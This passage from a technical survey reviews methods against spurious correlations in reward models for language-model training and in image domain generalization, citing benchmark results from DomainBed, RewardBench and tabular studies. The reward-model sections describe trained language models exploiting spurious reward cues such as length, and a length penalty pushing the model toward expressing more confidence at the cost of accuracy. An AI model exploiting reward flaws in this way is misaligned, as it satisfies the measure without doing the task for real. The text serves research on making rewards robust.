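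Training a flexible model on the enlarged data does not necessarily remove the arrow from A to the choice, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does. The model could learn that an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one, two off-topic answers tie, and the longer of two on-topic answers wins. This rule fits all the added comparisons and still uses length in the original ones.

The evidence for RRM is therefore experimental. Liu and colleagues used reward models to rank answers from Gemma-2-9b-it, a language model, and then trained that model on the rankings. The table shows the trained model's win rates against GPT-4. The length-controlled rate uses a regression to remove the effect of length on the judge. ODIN, an earlier method, learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score.

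| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

The ties target artefacts most directly but add less than one point, so most of the gain must come from the comparisons that an on-topic answer wins.

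Crome, the method of Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also changes the causal attributes. In its graph, an answer has causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, and the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. A large language model lists the causal attributes and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. In terms of the photographs, it replaces the cow and tries to keep the pasture. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. With Δ for the difference between two scores, the loss is

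−Σ log σ(Δ) over ordinary and rewritten pairs, plus λ Σ −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over ties.

The second term is smallest when Δ = 0. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would reward unequal scores.)

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce the rewrites. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a model that compares two answers directly.

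| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type, but a lower Chat-Hard score in three of them. Some of its advantage probably comes from information about good answers supplied by Gemini. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the rewrites, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. In that setting, Crome was also hardly less sensitive to wording than RRM. Rewording the test items without changing their meaning lowered Crome's score by 17.3 points, RRM's by 17.9 and the ordinary model's by 20.6.

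Srivastava and colleagues prove that causal rewrites can identify the true reward even with very many spurious attributes, assuming that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Length breaks this assumption, because supplying a missing fact makes an answer longer. They rely on the unrelated questions to deal with such attributes.

A successor to these methods tries to measure relevance directly. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from an answer. In their graph, an intention W in the prompt and an independent artefact Z produce the answer. With s for the reconstruction error, k for a fixed weight, and c and r marking the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

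−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)),

which in effect subtracts k · s from the score an ordinary reward model would learn. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder favoured an original answer over a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but between chosen and rejected answers it did no better than chance. It therefore detects padding and drift, and the human comparisons still have to supply everything else about quality. Refusing a harmful request can look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the extra term off when it conflicts too strongly with the human choice.

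### An information bottleneck

The variational remedy is InfoRM, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, base on the same principle as the information bottleneck for images. Its graph is just a chain from the text X to a hidden code S to the preference Y. The aim is to maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S|Y), and the trainable lower bound is

log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) − β [KL(p(S|x_w) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(S|x_l) ‖ N(0, I))].

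Here s_w and s_l are codes drawn for the chosen and rejected texts, and g turns a code into a score. The method has no decoder and, without domain labels, no term for stability across domains. The 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, keeps this objective.

A bottleneck keeps or discards cues according to how well they predict, whether or not they are causal. In the simplest case, each pair contains one long and one short answer, and one hidden number records only which kind an answer is. Storing that number improves the training objective if the longer answer wins in more than a fraction ½ + ½√β of pairs. At β = 0.1, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues, the threshold is about 66%. The bottleneck would then keep a length cue that is right 80% of the time and discard one that is right 60% of the time, but it would also discard a sign of real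 quality that is right only 60% of the time.

Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of models trained with other reward models. AlpacaFarm supplied prompts from outside the training data. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. The remaining percentages are ties.

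| Opponent | Helpful, wins | Helpful, losses | AlpacaFarm, wins | AlpacaFarm, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5% | 12.0% | 45.1% | 23.5% |
| Ordinary, with a KL penalty | 49.0% | 19.5% | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1% | 23.8% | 37.3% | 24.9% |
| WARM | 41.1% | 25.5% | 30.3% | 29.2% |

InfoRM also led to much shorter answers than the ordinary reward model. A judge biased towards long answers would have scored them lower, so that bias cannot explain InfoRM's wins over the ordinary model. On unfamiliar prompts, InfoRM leads WARM by only 1.1 points.

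CausalRM, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, is closer to DIVA and CSG. An encoder splits the language model's embedding h into a causal code z_c and a non-causal code z_nc. Only z_c determines the score. A decoder rebuilds h from both codes, and an adversary tries to predict the preference from z_nc, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to defeat it. The total loss is

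L_pref + λ₁ KL(z_c) + λ₂ L_rec + λ₃ KL(z_nc) − λ₄ L_adv,

where the KL terms compare each code with a standard Gaussian, L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_adv is the adversary's loss.

This objective can push length into z_c, the wrong code. As long as length helps predict the preference, the adversary can use it, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from z_nc. The decoder still needs length to rebuild h, which leaves only z_c to store it. Only the KL term for z_c discourages this. Yang and colleagues still report better reward accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery than the baselines, on mathematics problems and on the Anthropic comparisons. As with CSG on the shifted digits, the stated argument may not explain the improvement.

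### When length is part of the answer

Length can be a consequence of an answer's quality, whereas the pasture in a photograph of a cow is not part of the cow. A proof with all its steps, for example, is longer than one with a gap. Miao and colleagues distinguish detail, which they say people care about, from length itself, which they say people don't. But adding detail requires adding words, so the two remain correlated even if annotators have no bias.

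Suppose half of all answers are complete, and 80% of the complete answers but only 20% of the incomplete ones are long. A perfect reward model gives 1 to a complete answer and 0 to an incomplete one. Long answers then score 0.8 on average and short ones 0.2, and a penalty that enforces independence from length treats this gap as bias. Conditioning on whether an answer was chosen does not solve the problem. If annotators compare random pairs, choosing the complete answer when there is exactly one and tossing a coin otherwise, the long chosen answers still score 0.92 on average and the short ones 0.43.

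The experiments above give mixed evidence on whether these methods also do harm. ODIN raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points but lowered the raw win rate by 4. Whether that drop is a loss depends on what the missing 857 characters contained, which neither rate measures. RRM lowered the RewardBench reasoning score from 94.6% to 90.6% in the original study but raised it slightly in the comparison with Crome, where the training data were different.

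Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, isolated the effect of a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

setting λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeating each run with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. The model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly on TriviaQA, while its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues explain that spurious features correlate with one another and carry some information about quality, so that suppressing one leads the training to exploit another.

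Lamparth and colleagues prove that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, such as RewardBench, cannot show whether a correction to a reward model has worked. A successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The trained language model writes answers from a different distribution, and the corrected reward models may score those answers differently. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward and measuring changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another or lowering quality.

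## DomainBed and later tests of whether the methods help

Most image methods, like the corrections to reward models, were first evaluated with tests their inventors had designed. Each paper used its own datasets, network and way of choosing settings, so any of these could explain a reported lead over ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares ERM with eight specialised methods under the same conditions, including IRM, which both researchers had helped to develop. Wang and colleagues later ran causal balancing on the paper's test suite, DomainBed.

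### Equal conditions for nine methods

DomainBed contains Colored MNIST, rotated digits and five collections of larger images: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Each domain serves once as the test domain. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of a penalty. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in all.

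Every method started from the same network, a ResNet-50 for the larger images and a smaller network for the digits. Training on the larger images also used random crops, flips and colour changes for every method. The colour changes resemble the alterations that SDA selected for PACS, so ERM already has some of SDA's benefit here.

ERM with these settings beat the best published results on four datasets. It scored 98.0% on the rotated digits, compared with DIVA's 97.2%, and led by 1.2 points on PACS, 1.5 on VLCS and 2.0 on Office-Home. This comparison favours ERM, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a smaller network, and DIVA had trained on far fewer digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that the older methods might improve with the same techniques.

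The comparison under equal conditions is more informative, but its outcome depends on how one picks a network from the 20 candidates. DomainBed offers three rules:

- **Training domains:** set aside a fifth of the images from each training domain and pick the network with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Held-out domain:** leave out one training domain at a time, measure accuracy on it, pick the settings with the best average, and retrain on all the training domains.
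- **Test domain:** pick the network with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, since a user would have no such sample.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets under each rule. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, MLDG trains for transfer between the training domains, and MMD matches feature distributions across domains.

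| Method | Training domains | Held-out domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CDANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ERM by more than 0.9 points under any rule. IRM's lead of 0.3 points in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average is 1.8 points below ERM's.

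Tests on other kinds of data had similar results. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain on chest X-rays. They also cite a study of seven datasets, including satellite images, molecules and product reviews, in which neither IRM nor CORAL beat ERM on any dataset. Both were more than 10 points worse than ERM on the lymph-node images of Camelyon.

### How the choice of validation data changes a score

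On Colored MNIST, the rule for picking a network matters more than the method.

| Rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Held-out domain | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The scores near 52% are averages of two good results and one very bad one. Colour matches the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in the three domains. When one of the first two is the test domain, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour matches the label for only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. Shape is then the better cue and allows 75% accuracy. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour is the better cue in training, but relying on it gives 10% accuracy in the test. The three results average 53%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its baseline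 methods were accurate in the first two domains and failed in the reversed one. Adding another domain with mostly reversed colours brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, while adding a domain where colour matched the label 70% of the time did not.

The held-out rule probably does worse because it selects for networks that learn nothing. When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, a network trained on either one relies on colour and scores at most 20% on the other. A network that guesses scores 50%, so the rule selects its settings. Guessing in two test domains and relying on colour in the third would give an average of 37%, close to the reported scores.

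Images from the test domain show directly which networks ignore colour. IRM produces such networks at some settings, so choosing settings with these images helps it far more than it helps ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. *NICO++* (2023) introduces a collection of images designed to reduce the gain from tuning on the test domain.

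### Causal features in ordinary tables

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether causal features would help if a method found them, which DomainBed cannot show. They used tables with named columns, so the features did not have to be inferred from pixels. The 16 classification tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each had data from several domains.

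They sorted the features using published research. A causal feature almost certainly influences the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. The arguably causal set contains the causal features plus those whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs both ways. An anti-causal feature is an effect of the outcome. For a diagnosis of diabetes, education and past smoking are causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal. Diet is arguably causal, because people with diabetes may change what they eat.

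| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and selected them by their accuracy in the training domains.

| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both old and new domains, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
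| Models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| IRM, REx and three related methods did no better than standard models with arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

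The causal sets' low accuracy is unsurprising because the sets are so small. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, but they did not beat the full set either. In 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy fell by about the same amount with the arguably causal set as with the full set.

Mistakes in sorting individual columns do not seem to explain the results. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the columns for each task, and only one task had subsets that clearly beat the full set. That task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. Leaving out the skill the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, although the skill is plainly a cause. Algorithms that search for causes automatically did not help, and one listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

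These results are consistent with the theory. If a table contains every direct cause of the outcome, and the new domain differs only by interventions on the features, a predictor based on the causes has the lowest worst-case loss. Another predictor may do better when the change is mild. Nastl and Hardt dispute only that real tables usually meet these conditions, and argue that advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

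They also suggest why using all features may work best. They argue that if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. The two countries with cows and camels are also reweighted versions of each other, but their weights depend on the animal too, so the best prediction from the landscape reverses.

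### The dispute over stable features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposed causal features were unstable. In the three tasks where using all the features had the largest advantage, the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains included many that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal, such as birthplace and race for income. For many other features, the relation hardly changed. They conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or unmeasured confounders affected both features and outcome.

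They support this with a simulation in which the outcome is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features that they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. The full set predicted better when s stayed at 1 in the test data, and x alone predicted better when s changed to −1.

In this equation, suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the training data are unlimited, and B is the sum of the squared coefficients in b. The squared error in the test domain is then 1 + (1 − s)²B with all features and 1 + s²B with x alone. The causal predictor, which uses x alone, has the lower error only if s is below ½, so the influence of r has to shrink by more than half. At s = −1, its error is 1 + B, compared with 1 + 4B for the predictor that uses all features.

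However, r appears in the equation for y, so if that equation describes how y arises, r is a cause of y, but its effect changes. The simulation therefore shows the value of stable features, whether or not they are causal. Machlanski and colleagues stress that a non-causal relation can be stable across all the domains in a study. For example, symptoms are often stable signs of an illness.

The two papers agree that choosing columns by causal knowledge did not work on these tables. Mistakes in labeling which columns are causal would explain the failure even if the theory is correct, but a user who relies on the same research would probably make the same mistakes.

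The study is less damaging to DIVA, CSG or LaCIM than it may appear, because Nastl and Hardt count only causes of the outcome as causal. In an X-ray, the shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, so their definition would exclude it, while the image methods would keep it as a causal factor. The improvement from adding anti-causal features is consistent with keeping such effects. But anti-causal features alone did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the five tasks, so an effect of the outcome is not always a stable sign of it.

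### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful correlations

ERM may also do well on the image benchmarks because relying on shortcuts does not lower accuracy in their test domains. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine accuracy on the line, a pattern across many models in which those with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in the test domains. They establish conditions under which a test can reveal reliance on a spurious correlation, and show that a benchmark meeting those conditions should not have a strong pattern of this kind, but most leading benchmarks do.

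In Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that follows colour for a share w of the images and shape for the rest has an accuracy of 75 + 10w percent in training and 75 − 65w percent in the test domain. Each point gained in training by relying on colour therefore lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. If colour matched the label for 80% of the test images instead of 10%, test accuracy would be 75 + 5w percent, and the classifier that relied most on colour would be the most accurate in both training and test, even though the correlation had weakened. Relying on colour lowers test accuracy only if colour matches the label for fewer than 75% of the test images.

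Few of the common datasets have such a change by design. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets whose domains are likely to affect the relation between image and label. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise describes the other six as tests of unfamiliar domains rather than spurious correlations. It adds that two popular tests with spurious correlations, Waterbirds (birds paired with backgrounds) and the hair-colour task on CelebA (faces), have no unseen domain. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, class frequencies differ between African and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer.

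Natural photographs can still contain harmful correlations. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on TerraIncognita and on a version of PACS with a spurious correlation. Accuracy on the line does not rule out such correlations, because a collection of models usually includes some that are better at everything, which can raise their accuracy both in and out of distribution and hide the harm a shortcut does.

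Averaging over a test set can also hide the harm from a spurious correlation. If 80% of the test photographs show an animal in its usual landscape, a classifier that relies more on landscape does better on those and worse on the rest, and its average accuracy may still rise. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for the images on which accuracy falls. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets, some with more than half the test images, on which models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. A search for such images will pick up some by chance, so the pattern is convincing only if it also holds for models not used in the search.

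In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that even among benchmarks built around spurious correlations, the best methods on one often do poorly on another. They define three requirements for a meaningful benchmark, conclude that some benchmarks do not meet them, and advise users to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

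### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that follows the background may still have learned to recognise the animal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. They trained networks with ERM on several versions of the data and tested them on the original images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

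| Training images | Original test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All four networks recognised the birds almost equally well when the images had no background. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background had learned what the birds look like. It failed on the original images because it gave the background too much weight.

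Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its score for the bird and its score for the background. This suggests a remedy they call deep feature reweighting, which keeps the ERM network's features and retrains only the last layer, on a small set of images in which bird and background are uncorrelated. The retraining takes little compute because it amounts to fitting a logistic regression. The method matched or beat the best earlier methods on the standard tests of spurious correlation.

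If the animal were half hidden behind a bush, the new last layer would predict "camel" without using the pasture. CSG-ind does the same after changing the prior of its generative model.

The networks' features for the bird images might have come partly from pretraining on ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of small pictures, one above the other. The lower picture determined the label, and the upper picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was an easy but spurious cue. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could use the networks' features to identify the lower picture's class almost as well as if the cue had been absent.

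When the cue always matched the label, the original classifiers misclassified every image in the worst group. A new linear classifier still did well if the lower picture showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. ERM can therefore fail to learn a causal factor that is much harder to recognise than a perfectly correlated cue.

### What this means for disentanglement

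If the features already contain the causal factor, separating it from everything else may be unnecessary. The rotation that mixes shape and landscape in a plain VAE makes no difference to a linear classifier, because a weighted sum of the two coordinates recovers the shape. Retraining the last layer therefore has a much weaker requirement than CSG or LaCIM, which need codes that separate the causal factor from the rest.

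It requires a set of images in which the spurious correlation is absent, and collecting one usually means recording the background of each image. DIVA needs only the domain of each image, and CSG needs neither. A hospital that wants to use a classifier at an unknown site may have no suitable set, since it doesn't know which attributes will change there.

Later work relaxes this requirement. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) retrain the last layer with more weight on examples that the ERM network predicts poorly, much as PI does with whole networks. They report better results than other methods that work without records of the attribute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* notes that retraining the last layer can help even when the images used for it have the same imbalance as the training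 set, so the method's success does not by itself prove that balanced data corrected the weights. The paper tests one explanation, based on how features of the same class cluster late in training, and finds no support for it.

Good features also do not guarantee success on every dataset. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, but only 50% on FMoW, all well above the best earlier results. Accuracy alone does not show whether a network failed to learn the right feature or learned it but gave it too little weight, so *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes an evaluation that splits the error into components.

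### Large-scale pretraining

Most image classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a large dataset, which makes it harder to say which domains are unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that weights from supervised training on ImageNet leak information about the test domain. The leak is greatest when the test domain resembles ImageNet and absent when it is very different. In DomainBed, ERM scored 97.8% on the photographs in PACS and 79.1% on the sketches, which fits this account, though photographs may also be easier to classify.

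Training from scratch would remove the leak, but the paper points out that few people would build a classifier that way, and that PACS and VLCS are too small for it. Every method in DomainBed starts from the same weights, so the leak does not directly favour any one of them. But it can make them all look better at handling new domains than they are, and leave less room for a specialised method to improve.

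The size of the pretrained model can matter more than the method. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's smallest image network with the largest raised average accuracy by 10 points, while their own method, TDCRL, added between 2 and 3 points to plain CLIP. The four datasets in these experiments mostly test unfamiliar styles and collections, so the scores do not measure how much CLIP relies on spurious correlations.

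Training on more data does not remove a correlation present in that data. De Jong and colleagues examined pathology models trained on large archives and found that the medical centre could still be identified from their embeddings. Kirichenko and colleagues found that large ImageNet models relied on background and texture, and that retraining the last layer for a few minutes reduced this reliance. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

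In language, variational methods such as InfoRM and CausalRM already work with large pretrained models. For images, the original papers on DIVA, CSG, LaCIM and causal balancing contain no experiments with vision-language models such as CLIP. Causal balancing was tested on all of DomainBed, but nearly all of its average gain over CORAL came from Colored MNIST. The four papers therefore do not show whether a separate causal code would improve on a large pretrained model with a retrained last layer.
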